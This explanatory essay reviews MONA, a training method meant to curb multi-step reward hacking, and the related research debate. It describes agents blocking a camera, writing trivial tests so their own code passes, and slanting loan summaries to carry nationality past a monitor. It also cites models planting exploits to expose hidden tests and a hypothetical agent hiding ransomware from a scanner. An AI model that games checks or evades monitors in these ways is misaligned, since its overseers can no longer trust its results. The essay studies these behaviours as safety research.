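$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, \pi(s_j))\Big] \Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the ways things might turn out. Myopic training keeps only $r(s_i, a)$, and MONA adds an approval term to supply the missing foresight:

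$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the action and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

The change to an existing training program is small. For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and then apply the usual policy-gradient update.

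Good enough approval can make up for the short horizon. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would expect to collect from that point on. At each step, the learner then chooses the action that would work best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a learner following this rule earns at least as much on average as the expert, so MONA can do better than imitation. If the expert acts optimally, the learner does too.

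These proofs concern the reward as the designer wrote it. If cheating earns the most reward, the best player cheats, and a learner trained on that player's forecasts will also cheat, one approved step at a time. To prevent this, the forecasts must come from an overseer who imagines the task being done as intended.

A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In the version with a horizon parameter $M$, training counts the immediate rewards from now until $M$ steps later, and a single approval covers everything after that:

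$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, \pi(s_j)) + r^A\big(s_{i+M+1}, \pi(s_{i+M+1})\big)\Big]$$

Rewards beyond that limit drop out of the sum completely, whereas a discount factor above zero only shrinks them.

Rewards beyond the horizon can still influence an action indirectly when the horizon is longer than one step. If training adjusts the first action partly by what the second action earns, the adjustment depends on how the learner will take the second action, which depends on rewards at the third step. Farquhar and colleagues expect this influence to be milder than in ordinary long-horizon training but say it is hard to predict.

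### What the learner gains by controlling

The paper's main theorem uses a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects, to compare what a learner could gain by influencing different parts of the world. The learner has a control incentive over something, such as a later state, if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a reward that counts in the learner's objective.

Under the ordinary objective, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the episode. Each of these states affects a reward that counts toward the objective. The learner therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. For example, a coding agent can gain by planting something in its first submission that will be useful in its fourth.

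Under MONA, the paths that count are much shorter. The learner has a control incentive over the state its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. Later states and rewards don't count when training adjusts that action, so the learner gains nothing by arranging them in advance.

A learner can still win approval by making an action look more promising to the overseer than it is, for instance by describing it misleadingly. But it gains nothing from flattering her today so that she rates its work more generously tomorrow, because tomorrow's rating doesn't count toward the reward for today's action.

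The proof is short once the diagram is drawn, so the theorem is as reliable as the diagram. If the overseer looked at results before giving approval, the diagram would need arrows from later states to the approval, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

The theorem also doesn't rule out reaching a hack by chance. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a shorter horizon doesn't always mean less total reward. In their example, one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while another gives −1, then 10, then −100. A one-step learner compares 1 with −1, takes the first path and ends up with 91. A two-step learner compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. A myopic learner could be led into a long reward hack in the same way, if every step towards it happened to look good. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such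 hacks, since few long hacks will look good at every step by chance.

### A camera, a hole and two boxes

The simplest of the three experiments, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4×4 board with a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes that the agent can push. A camera in the bottom right corner points at the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, or after 50 steps.

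The designers want the agent to put one box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box, put the other in the hole unseen, and then push in the first box too.

Suppose, for illustration, that the honest route takes 8 steps and the hack takes 25. The honest route scores $1 - 0.08 = 0.92$ and the hack scores $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$. The penalty for extra steps can't make the honest route score higher, because even a hack that used all 50 steps would score 1.5, and an honest run always scores less than 1.

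For MONA, the researchers set the approval for a move to what an ideal player could still expect to earn after it. This player puts one box in the hole and leaves the other alone. Suppose the first move of the honest route leaves 7 steps to go, so its approval is 0.93. A move towards blocking the camera is a detour that leaves 9 steps to go, so its approval is 0.91. The agent also loses 0.01 for each move.

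| What training compares | Start of the honest route | Start of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward for the episode | 0.92 | 1.75 |
| Immediate reward plus approval for the first move | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The overseer only has to see that the move doesn't help get one box into the hole, even if she doesn't recognise that the agent is about to block the camera.

Training on one step at a time helps prevent the hack by removing the later reward as a reason to take the early steps. If the agent reached a state where the camera was blocked, one box was in the hole and the other was next to it, the next push would earn an immediate reward of 1. A short horizon wouldn't make that push less attractive. Only a sufficiently low approval could.

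Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks on this task ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. The ordinary agents learned to block the camera, and the MONA agents learned to push in one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the exact rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agents hacked in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, so they confirm the original paper's results but aren't an independent replication.

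The researchers also varied the horizon, using an algorithm that calculates the best policy exactly instead of training a network. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough to produce the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made hacking more common. They then added random errors to the approval. In the worked example, the two moves differ by only 0.02, so even small errors could hide which one is better. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a horizon long enough for good performance and too short for the hack.

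The agent could also learn the task without approval, but only with a longer horizon that included the reward for a box. It hacked less without approval than with very inaccurate approval. So the short horizon is the main reason the agent doesn't hack, and approval is the main reason it is competent.

The longest safe horizon depends on the hack. In a version of the task with four boxes, the number the agent needed to block the camera varied from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it began to hack. The researchers could find the safe range because they knew the hack and could count how often it happened. A developer who doesn't know which hacks are possible has to guess the range, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend doing so cautiously.

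### Writing an exam and then taking it

The other two experiments used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first of these, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution and then wrote a program, which was scored on those tests. The setup was meant to represent future projects in which people can't fully check a system's work and rely on the system for part of the evaluation.

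A second copy of Gemini rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. This rating counted for a tenth as much as the program's score, which was the share of tests passed minus 0.002 for each character of code.

Suppose the model writes ten varied tests and its program passes seven of them. If all the tests are correct, it earns 0.1 for the tests and 0.7 for the program, ignoring the length penalty. If it writes the same trivial test ten times and its program passes every time, it earns 0.1 and 1.0. The trivial tests are therefore worth 0.3 more with a horizon of two steps, but the same as the varied tests with a horizon of one.

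The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds and measured the real quality of the programs with separate tests not used in training. The ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on the agents' own tests, but it did badly on the separate tests, where the MONA agent scored much higher.

The ordinary agent's tests became narrower before the scores clearly showed hacking. After 300 to 400 training steps, the agents were given the task of writing a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one easy test ten times. For a list-sorting task, it wrote a test using a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Sorting the list would have taken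 eight more characters, which would have reduced its reward by 0.016.

The MONA agent's varied tests presumably came from what the model already tended to do before this training, since neither agent was rewarded for variety. One-step training removed the advantage of trivial tests but gave no advantage to good ones, so if the model had started out writing trivial tests, the rating it received would have done little to change that.

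### Loan decisions

In the third experiment, the model judged invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary of an application, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on that summary. The researchers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality. A second model monitored the summaries and imposed a penalty of up to 1 on any that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The decision earned a reward of 1 if it matched the correct answer in the data and −1 if it didn't.

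The data was designed to reward the use of nationality. An applicant's income and expenses indicated the correct answer in 70% of cases, while nationality indicated it in all of them. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4$, while an agent that uses it can reach 1.

Over five random seeds, the ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, and the MONA agent reached roughly 0.4. The monitor flagged almost nothing for either agent, with average penalties below 0.002. To test whether the decisions depended on nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, so the correct answers stayed the same. This sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but had little effect on the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent had learned to rely on nationality, and the monitor had mostly failed to detect it.

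Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the loan hack needed both steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting the copy decide. Early in training, the copy earned nearly as much as the agent, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the agent earned roughly twice as much as the copy, which suggests it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the summaries.

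Because nearly every summary earned the same reward, the MONA agent could not have learned much about writing them. Its summaries probably kept leaving out nationality because nothing pushed them to change, and most of what it learned was how to make decisions from them. The method still succeeded, since the same monitor gave no protection under ordinary training. But the result is weak evidence of how well approval can teach a model to do something new.

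In all three experiments, both versions of the learner received the same rewards for the same behaviour, apart from the approval added in the camera task. In the coding and loan tasks, even the last reward depended on whether the program passed or the decision was correct. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the short horizon more directly than the effect of replacing outcome reward with approval reward.

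### The part played by starting habits

A short horizon could reduce hacking by keeping the learner from ever trying the hack, or by stopping training from strengthening the hack when the learner does try it. Only the second effect would help with a model that already tends to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues took an agent that always hacked the camera task and trained it further with MONA. It stopped hacking and learned to push in one box, in about as many training steps as an agent starting from scratch. They ran this experiment three times, with similar results. MONA removed a hack the agent had already learned, at least in this small world and with approval from an ideal player.

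The other check came from a mistake in one run of the loan experiment. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more if its summary mentioned nationality. This barely changed the result. The ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality, and its decisions still came to depend on it.

The agent could have earned an easy reward of up to 1 by naming the applicant's nationality in the summary, and then used that information to make a perfect decision. Farquhar and colleagues think the agent didn't name the nationality because the model already strongly tended not to mention it before this training began, and training can only strengthen behavior that a model tries.

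The simplified arithmetic of the pointless remark shows how large this effect can be. If a model does something with probability $p$, and doing it earns $d$ more than not doing it, the average push towards doing it is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,d$$

If the model mentions nationality in half of its summaries and doing so raises its reward by 1, the push toward mentioning it is 0.25. If the model mentions it in one summary out of 10,000, the push is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times weaker. At that rate, a mention would appear about once in every 625 batches of 16, the batch size the researchers used. In the meantime, training strengthens other rewarded behaviors that occur more often.

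Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is the behaviour the monitor can't detect. That may well happen in other systems. In the loan task, however, the agent did the same thing when the monitor's reward accidentally favoured openness, so the threat of a penalty can't explain why the summaries didn't mention nationality.

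Like the Brelands' pigs, which kept rooting at their coins even though they lost food by doing so, the loan agent kept an old tendency despite a reward that should have overcome it. But the pigs had been fed for carrying coins to the bank for weeks before they started rooting, whereas the loan agent had hardly ever mentioned nationality and so had little experience of the reward. More training made the pigs worse, but the reversed reward would probably have overcome the loan agent's tendency quickly if someone had first shown the agent a few hundred summaries that mentioned nationality. No one has reported trying this. The agent's tendency also came from earlier training, which developers can change, while the pigs' came from evolution.

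A model's starting habits can also affect whether hacking appears at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to make two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learn to exploit flawed programming tasks. The researchers varied the exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts the model had, and in some training they showed it feedback on its first try, but they failed to produce hacking by reinforcement learning. If MONA had been applied to these models, it would have appeared to prevent all hacking while having no effect. A test of MONA needs an ordinary agent that learns to hack for comparison, as all three DeepMind experiments had.

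### How much the experiments can show

The coding and loan tasks had two steps each, so a long horizon meant looking ahead one step. Only the camera task needed a long plan, and its agent was a small network or a table of values that contained no information about the world outside the board. None of the experiments tested a capable language model on a hack spread over many steps, the case MONA is meant for.

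Gemini was already good at the coding problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, so that it would have something to learn. They say that without this instruction, ordinary training still led to hacking and MONA didn't, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. They also think the instruction affected what the model tried during training in ways that are hard to trace.

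Farquhar and colleagues also built a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but it gave no clear result. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The ordinarily trained agents tried various ways of coordinating, some of which worked for a while, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The MONA agents did the same, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up, which was more complicated than in the other tasks.

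MONA also has a drawback that didn't show up in these tasks because they were too simple. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have rated that move poorly in advance, so an agent trained on her approval would be unlikely to learn it. MONA keeps agents from learning plans that people don't understand, whether those plans are harmful or excellent. This restriction would bring no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. It makes more sense for tasks where nobody can be sure that a high score means good work.

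For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first and to keep MONA for more capable systems, or for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. In the comments on a blog post he wrote with Farquhar and Lindner, also titled *MONA*, Shah said that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. He added that the team had tried more realistic tasks but had found it very hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, and that most of the team had since moved on to other projects.

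### Evidence from larger agents

Reward hacking has since become much easier to find. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models one session each on 38 research tasks, without encouraging them to cheat. Every model hacked at least three tasks, for a total of 105 hacks. In one task, every model that ran the certification step built its own evaluation and graded itself on it, much as the ordinary agent did in DeepMind's coding experiment.

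Longer tasks seem to make reward hacking worse. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between coding agents' measured and real performance widened as the agents were allowed more steps. But this result is about how long agents work on a task after training, not how far ahead rewards were counted during training, so it doesn't show that a shorter training horizon would help.

A search of work published up to December 2026 found no test of MONA on a larger language-model agent. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) still lists reward hacking in multi-turn training as a subject for future research. However, a few recent experiments are relevant to whether MONA would work at that scale.

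In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small grids described in text. In one grid, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns a reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step onto one of these tiles and back off it repeatedly. The two largest models scored about 22 on the reward they were trained on and close to 0 on a hidden measure of real progress, on which completing laps would have scored about 50. Before training, all the models had done badly on both measures, so the gap came from the training.

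Çağatan and Zhao suspected that the training gave too little information about which steps had earned the reward, so they tried an algorithm that also compares different actions taken from the same position. They tested it on two other grids. In one, a shortcut crosses a tile that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the models took the shortcut just as before. They explain that the models are competent enough to find the nearest reward at once and then never try the safe route, so the algorithm can't compare that route with the shortcut.

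An algorithm with better credit assignment still identifies which steps led to a high total reward, so its horizon is no shorter. An overseer who disapproved of the shortcut could lower its reward directly, even if the model had never tried the safe route. But this would work only if she recognised the shortcut as a bad step, and no one has tried it on these grids.

In other systems, a short horizon might make no difference because the hacks fit into a single step. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model over whole conversations. A reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the training reward was the average of these scores. Each reply thus received something like approval, but the horizon was the entire conversation. The model learned mostly the same tricks as in training on single replies, such as asking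 several questions at once or offering the user a list of options. These tricks raise the score of the reply that contains them, so a one-reply horizon would reward them just as much.

Developers of coding agents have had good results with monitoring. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) used a monitor to detect hacks during training and correct the reward. On three sets of programming tasks, the average rate of attempted hacks fell from 37.8% to 1.3%, and the share of tasks the agent solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These results support the advice to try monitoring first. Monitoring also avoids MONA's restriction to plans an overseer can foresee.

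However, a monitor can correct only the hacks it detects, and these figures include only detected hacks. MONA's supporters expect it to be most useful where detection fails, as happened in the loan task. Comparing the two methods fairly would require a large agent, a long task and a hack that the monitor misses but researchers can measure another way.

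## How much may the approver know about results?

Suppose an AI agent working on a project emails a supplier. An overseer who must rate the email immediately has to guess how the supplier will respond, and she may guess badly. She can rate it more accurately if she waits for the reply, but then the agent earns approval for whatever produced a good reply, including things in the email that she didn't notice or understand. This can bring back the outcome-seeking that rewarding approved actions was meant to prevent.

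### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways an overseer could decide what to approve, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The surveyor who pays a roofer by stage could use any of them to judge the roofer's flashing.

| Source of the approval | What the surveyor would do |
|---|---|
| Forecast, with the overseer finishing the job | Ask whether this flashing would help her if she had to finish the roof |
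| Forecast, with the agent finishing the job | Ask whether it will help, given that the roofer will carry on |
| Forecast by a stronger predictor | Hire engineers, or open a betting market on leaks |
| Trial run finished by the overseer | Copy the roof so far, finish the copy herself and turn a hose on it |
| Trial run finished by the agent | Have the roofer finish the copy, then turn a hose on it |
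| The real outcome | Wait until spring and look at the ceiling |

A surveyor who imagines finishing the roof herself approves only of steps she could build on. This is very safe, but it gives the roofer no credit for a method she couldn't carry out, even if she can see that it would work. Judging a plan is usually easier than making and executing one, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often be able to forecast how useful an action will be if the agent continues. They class the ratings in their main coding and loan experiments as forecasts of this kind.

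Having a stronger predictor make the forecast allows more ambitious plans, but the predictor may not share the overseer's standards. In the loan task, where the agent is supposed to ignore nationality, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary contains a hidden hint about nationality and bet that the agent will score well. The overseer would see a high price and reward the hint without knowing it was there. Although the traders haven't seen the result, they make money by predicting it rather than by judging whether the method is acceptable.

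If the overseer finishes a trial run herself, the agent can't gain from hacks she would be very unlikely to complete, but it can still gain by leaving something that nudges her into completing one by accident. If the agent finishes the trial run, the incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the main remaining protection is against hacks that depend on something the simulator lacks. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases her approval on the total reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

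### The frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested one kind of trial run in the loan task. The agent wrote its summary, and a model that training did not change used it to make the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The horizon was still one step, and the agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later self.

Reward hacking came back anyway. The correct answer in the data was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone. Changing only the nationality in the applications changed the decisions.

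An agent trained in the ordinary way had learned the same strategy, and two of its summaries show how subtle it is. Both describe a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the agent wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When it listed her as English, the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income and suggested further checks on her employment history.

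A short horizon doesn't help here, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the frozen model decides correctly on 70% of neutral summaries, which gives an average of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If a slanted tone corrects half of its mistakes, it is right 85% of the time and the average rises to $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$. The approval for the summary includes the later result of the frozen model's decision, and therefore the whole gain of 0.3, so even a learner that considers only its immediate reward will learn to slant the tone.

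### An overseer that learns to forecast

Heath tested a different substitute for human foresight in the camera task, where the agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking the camera. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

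The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and apparently failed in nearly all the others. Agents with perfect approval did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. The best agent had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and most of Heath's results come from a single run per setting. He warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so we can't tell whether the approval prevented hacking or was too weak to teach the agent anything. With more training, the agent might learn the task or start hacking.

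One of the classifiers in Heath's overseer had also been trained specifically to recognise the hack. A real overseer might lack this advantage, because developers can train such a classifier only if they already know what to look for.

### Is approval just a prediction of consequences?

In 2020, AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated whether approval differs from outcome reward. Ngo argued that an overseer who can train a competent agent through approval must already be predicting outcomes. To reward an agent for making the right bolt for a rocket, for example, she has to know that the rocket will need that bolt months later. He thought it would be much easier to let the agent act and then reward it based on the results.

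He also pointed out that any approval can be rewritten as a reward for a far-sighted learner. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation that follows, the equivalent reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Suppose the overseer gives an action an approval score of 8 and the best next action, which ends the task, a score of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action's reward is $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$. The last action's reward is 10 because nothing follows it. A learner that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards values the first action at $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, which equals its approval score. This learner therefore prefers the same actions as one that considers only immediate approval, and Ngo concluded that a short horizon doesn't make a learner safe by itself.

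Shah accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to make the conversion, because the learner would then have to work out which action deserved credit, which approval already shows. His main defence of approval was that small errors in it were unlikely to make a disastrous plan the best one. A small error in a simple outcome reward can do this, partly because gaining power and resources helps with almost any goal. But a person who saw the agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries would disapprove. Ngo replied that a person who noticed this could also penalize it through an outcome reward. Shah answered that people were better at judging actions than at designing rewards.

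They came closer to agreement on whether to wait for results before rating actions. Shah had suggested that trainers could record a sequence of actions and then rate each one separately. Ngo answered that this would restore the incentive for long plans. If ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking the final situation is excellent, and she sees that situation before she rates them, she will rate all ten highly, and training will strengthen them much as it would with a long horizon. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't let that many pass before rating them.

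Shah later became the senior author of the MONA paper, which excludes observed consequences from approval. But in 2025 he said he would probably let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent silly mistakes. An overseer who carelessly approved a click on "Menu" instead of "Book" would see the wrong page next and approve of going back.

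Ngo and Shah still disagreed about whether people can judge an action by anything other than its expected consequences. Shah thought they do so all the time, using habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, he said, and usually not because they have compared the outcomes. But he conceded that an overseer less capable than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped AI assistance would keep overseers more capable than the agent. If it doesn't, Ngo's objection becomes much harder to answer.

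### What is lost without results

An overseer who ignores results gives up actions like AlphaGo's Move 37, which even a panel of professionals would probably have rated poorly in advance. Letting AlphaGo play the game out many times could reveal the move's value, but the approval would then depend on simulated outcomes. This is harmless in Go, but in a simulated business it could reward fraud that the simulator doesn't penalize.

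Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, argues that the loss could be large enough to stop a powerful AI system from doing anything significant. In one of his examples, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the auditor can't tell because she hasn't followed the whole project. To reliably pick it out from thousands of similar proposals as the one that advances the design, she might have to repeat much of the work herself.

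Byrnes sees a similar problem when the system needs information. It might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, but the auditor can't check whether it really is unsure. Training therefore rewards requests that look to her as if they would resolve some confusion, whether or not they would resolve any confusion the system has.

He says this argument assumes that future systems will learn somewhat as human brains do, and that it may not apply to language models. For the systems of 2023, he thought the method might carry no penalty and might even help. He also accepts that it solves the narrower problem of accidentally rewarding an AI system for seeking power in the real world.

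Farquhar and colleagues agree that a MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinarily trained agent. They point out that the overseer can take much longer to judge an action than the agent takes to choose it, and could even commission a research project. The agent could also explain its proposal before the overseer rates it. The explanation would supply some of the context that Byrnes's auditor lacks, but they warn that it could make single-step hacking more likely. In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah added that an agent could still propose strategies nobody had thought of, as long as it could explain why they would work.

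Shah also noted that the agents improved in the coding and loan experiments, even though a less capable model could probably have provided the ratings. This is weak evidence against Byrnes's objection, because the tasks had only two steps and an overseer had very little context to miss.

### When seeing the result helps

The opposite approach, letting the rater see results before rating, has worked well against a different problem. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see three products' features, which the customer could not see. In standard training, the customer rated the assistant right after choosing what to buy. In the alternative, the customer learned whether the product met their requirement before rating the assistant. A larger language model played the customer and simulated the results.

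The researchers scored each choice by its actual value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest one cost $400 scored 0.8.

As assistants were trained on immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied but made worse choices. One assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution he needed, while an assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

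Liang and colleagues then tested assistants trained both ways on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight also reduced sycophancy, but much less. On a separate test, where lower is better, the assistant trained with hindsight scored 0.667 and the one trained without it scored 0.700. The model scored 0.685 before either kind of training.

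Farquhar and colleagues respond that flattery is a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They would rather address it by helping overseers judge single answers, because hindsight can make multi-step hacks possible again, as the frozen model did. But the two experiments also differ in what counted as a good result. The shopping assistant could change what a customer believed about a television but not whether it had 8K resolution, and the researchers measured something customers wanted. In the loan task, a decision counted as correct if it followed nationality, which the designers wanted the agent to ignore. Showing the overseer a result helps if the result is measured soundly, but otherwise the measure's errors carry over into the overseer's approval.

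### Step rewards made from outcomes

Developers often reward language models for individual steps in mathematical reasoning. Many of these rewards come from final answers, although they look like approval of the steps. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that having people label every step is extremely expensive, so researchers let a model complete the solution several times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer.

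*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two common versions. With $K$ completions, final answers $a^{(k)}$ and the correct answer $a^*$, the "soft" label for a step is the fraction that succeed:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big(a^{(k)} = a^*\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The "hard" label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer. If three of five completions do, the soft label is 0.6 and the hard label is 1.

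Neither label measures whether the step is correct. Suppose a step contains a mistake, but the model recovers and gets the right answer 20% of the time. With five completions, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, so the mistaken step will usually get a hard label of "correct".

This is a trial run finished by an AI model. Farquhar and colleagues specifically exclude it from MONA's approval, but it remains common. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the technique, along with PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels without separate labels for the steps. Another method rewards good reasoning about code only if the final program is correct.

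Such rewards can still be useful for learning. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the best step reward can be a model's advantage function, which measures how much better a step is than what the model would typically do there. It also proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from final outcomes needs more data than learning from step rewards by a factor that grows at most polynomially with task length. So the case for costly human judgement of each step has to rest more on safety than on efficiency. In mathematics, where a program can often check the answer, the safety benefit may be small.

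### The advice after 2025

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025. Shah explained that this was because there wasn't much serious reward hacking, which is no longer a good description. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then deliberately cheat, sometimes over several steps. Rogero described a similar case in 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol planted exploits in early submissions to expose hidden tests.

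Farquhar and colleagues' condition for using MONA is that developers can no longer reliably detect or fix hacking, so more hacking does not meet it by itself. They imagine an agent trained to make money that starts sending ransomware. A scanner would probably catch it at first. But if ordinary training penalized the agent whenever the scanner raised an alarm, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it. A MONA agent would have no such incentive, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

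The 2026 examples are by definition ones that somebody noticed, so they are more direct evidence for better monitoring than for MONA. A developer might also get more safety for the same loss of ability by using a weaker model or restricting what a strong one can do. A search of work published up to December 2026 found no revised advice from the DeepMind team.

In a comment after the paper came out, Shah said he was still keen on rewarding process but had never opposed outcome rewards for short tasks with checkable answers. He cared much more about long tasks with vague goals. He acknowledged signs that developers will use outcome rewards for those too, but didn't consider the question settled.

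## Does the learner start to work on the approver instead?

Myopic training on approval removes the reward for setting up later ratings, as the MONA theorem shows. But an action that merely looks good to the overseer still gets as much reward as one that is good, so the learner can learn to do careful work only where the overseer can see it.

Some arithmetic shows how much a learner can gain this way. Suppose a share $c$ of a model's answers is right, and the overseer approves right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Her approval rate is

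$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

If half the model's answers are right, and the approver approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, she approves 60% overall. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that she approves 65% of them, her overall approval rate rises to 72.5%. To reach that rate by being right more often, the model would have to raise its share of right answers from 50% to about 81%, which may be much harder on a difficult task than learning to be convincing.

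### The horse that watched his teacher

In the early 1900s a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of 13 people looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the performance in *Clever Hans* (1911).

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In the arithmetic tests, the horse Hans got 29 of 31 problems right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 of 31 when he didn't. Hans also found the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner hadn't worked out, but Hans's keeper was standing nearby and knew the weekdays for those four.

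Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't, and he strained at his ropes to see the questioner. He never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to be counting.

Hans was watching the questioner for tiny movements. The questioner leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Nobody had noticed these movements, not even the questioners. Once Pfungst knew the signals, he could make Hans tap as he pleased.

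Pfungst reconstructed how Hans learned this, and his account is convincing. Von Osten kept the horse on low rations and gave him carrots for right answers. Von Osten bent down to watch the hoof and, without realising it, straightened up at the correct tap. If Hans stopped then, he got a carrot. The straightening came before every carrot, while the wooden pins, balls and spoken numbers changed from one problem to the next. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movements shrank until observers could hardly see them. They became larger again after the tests with blinders, when Hans needed retraining.

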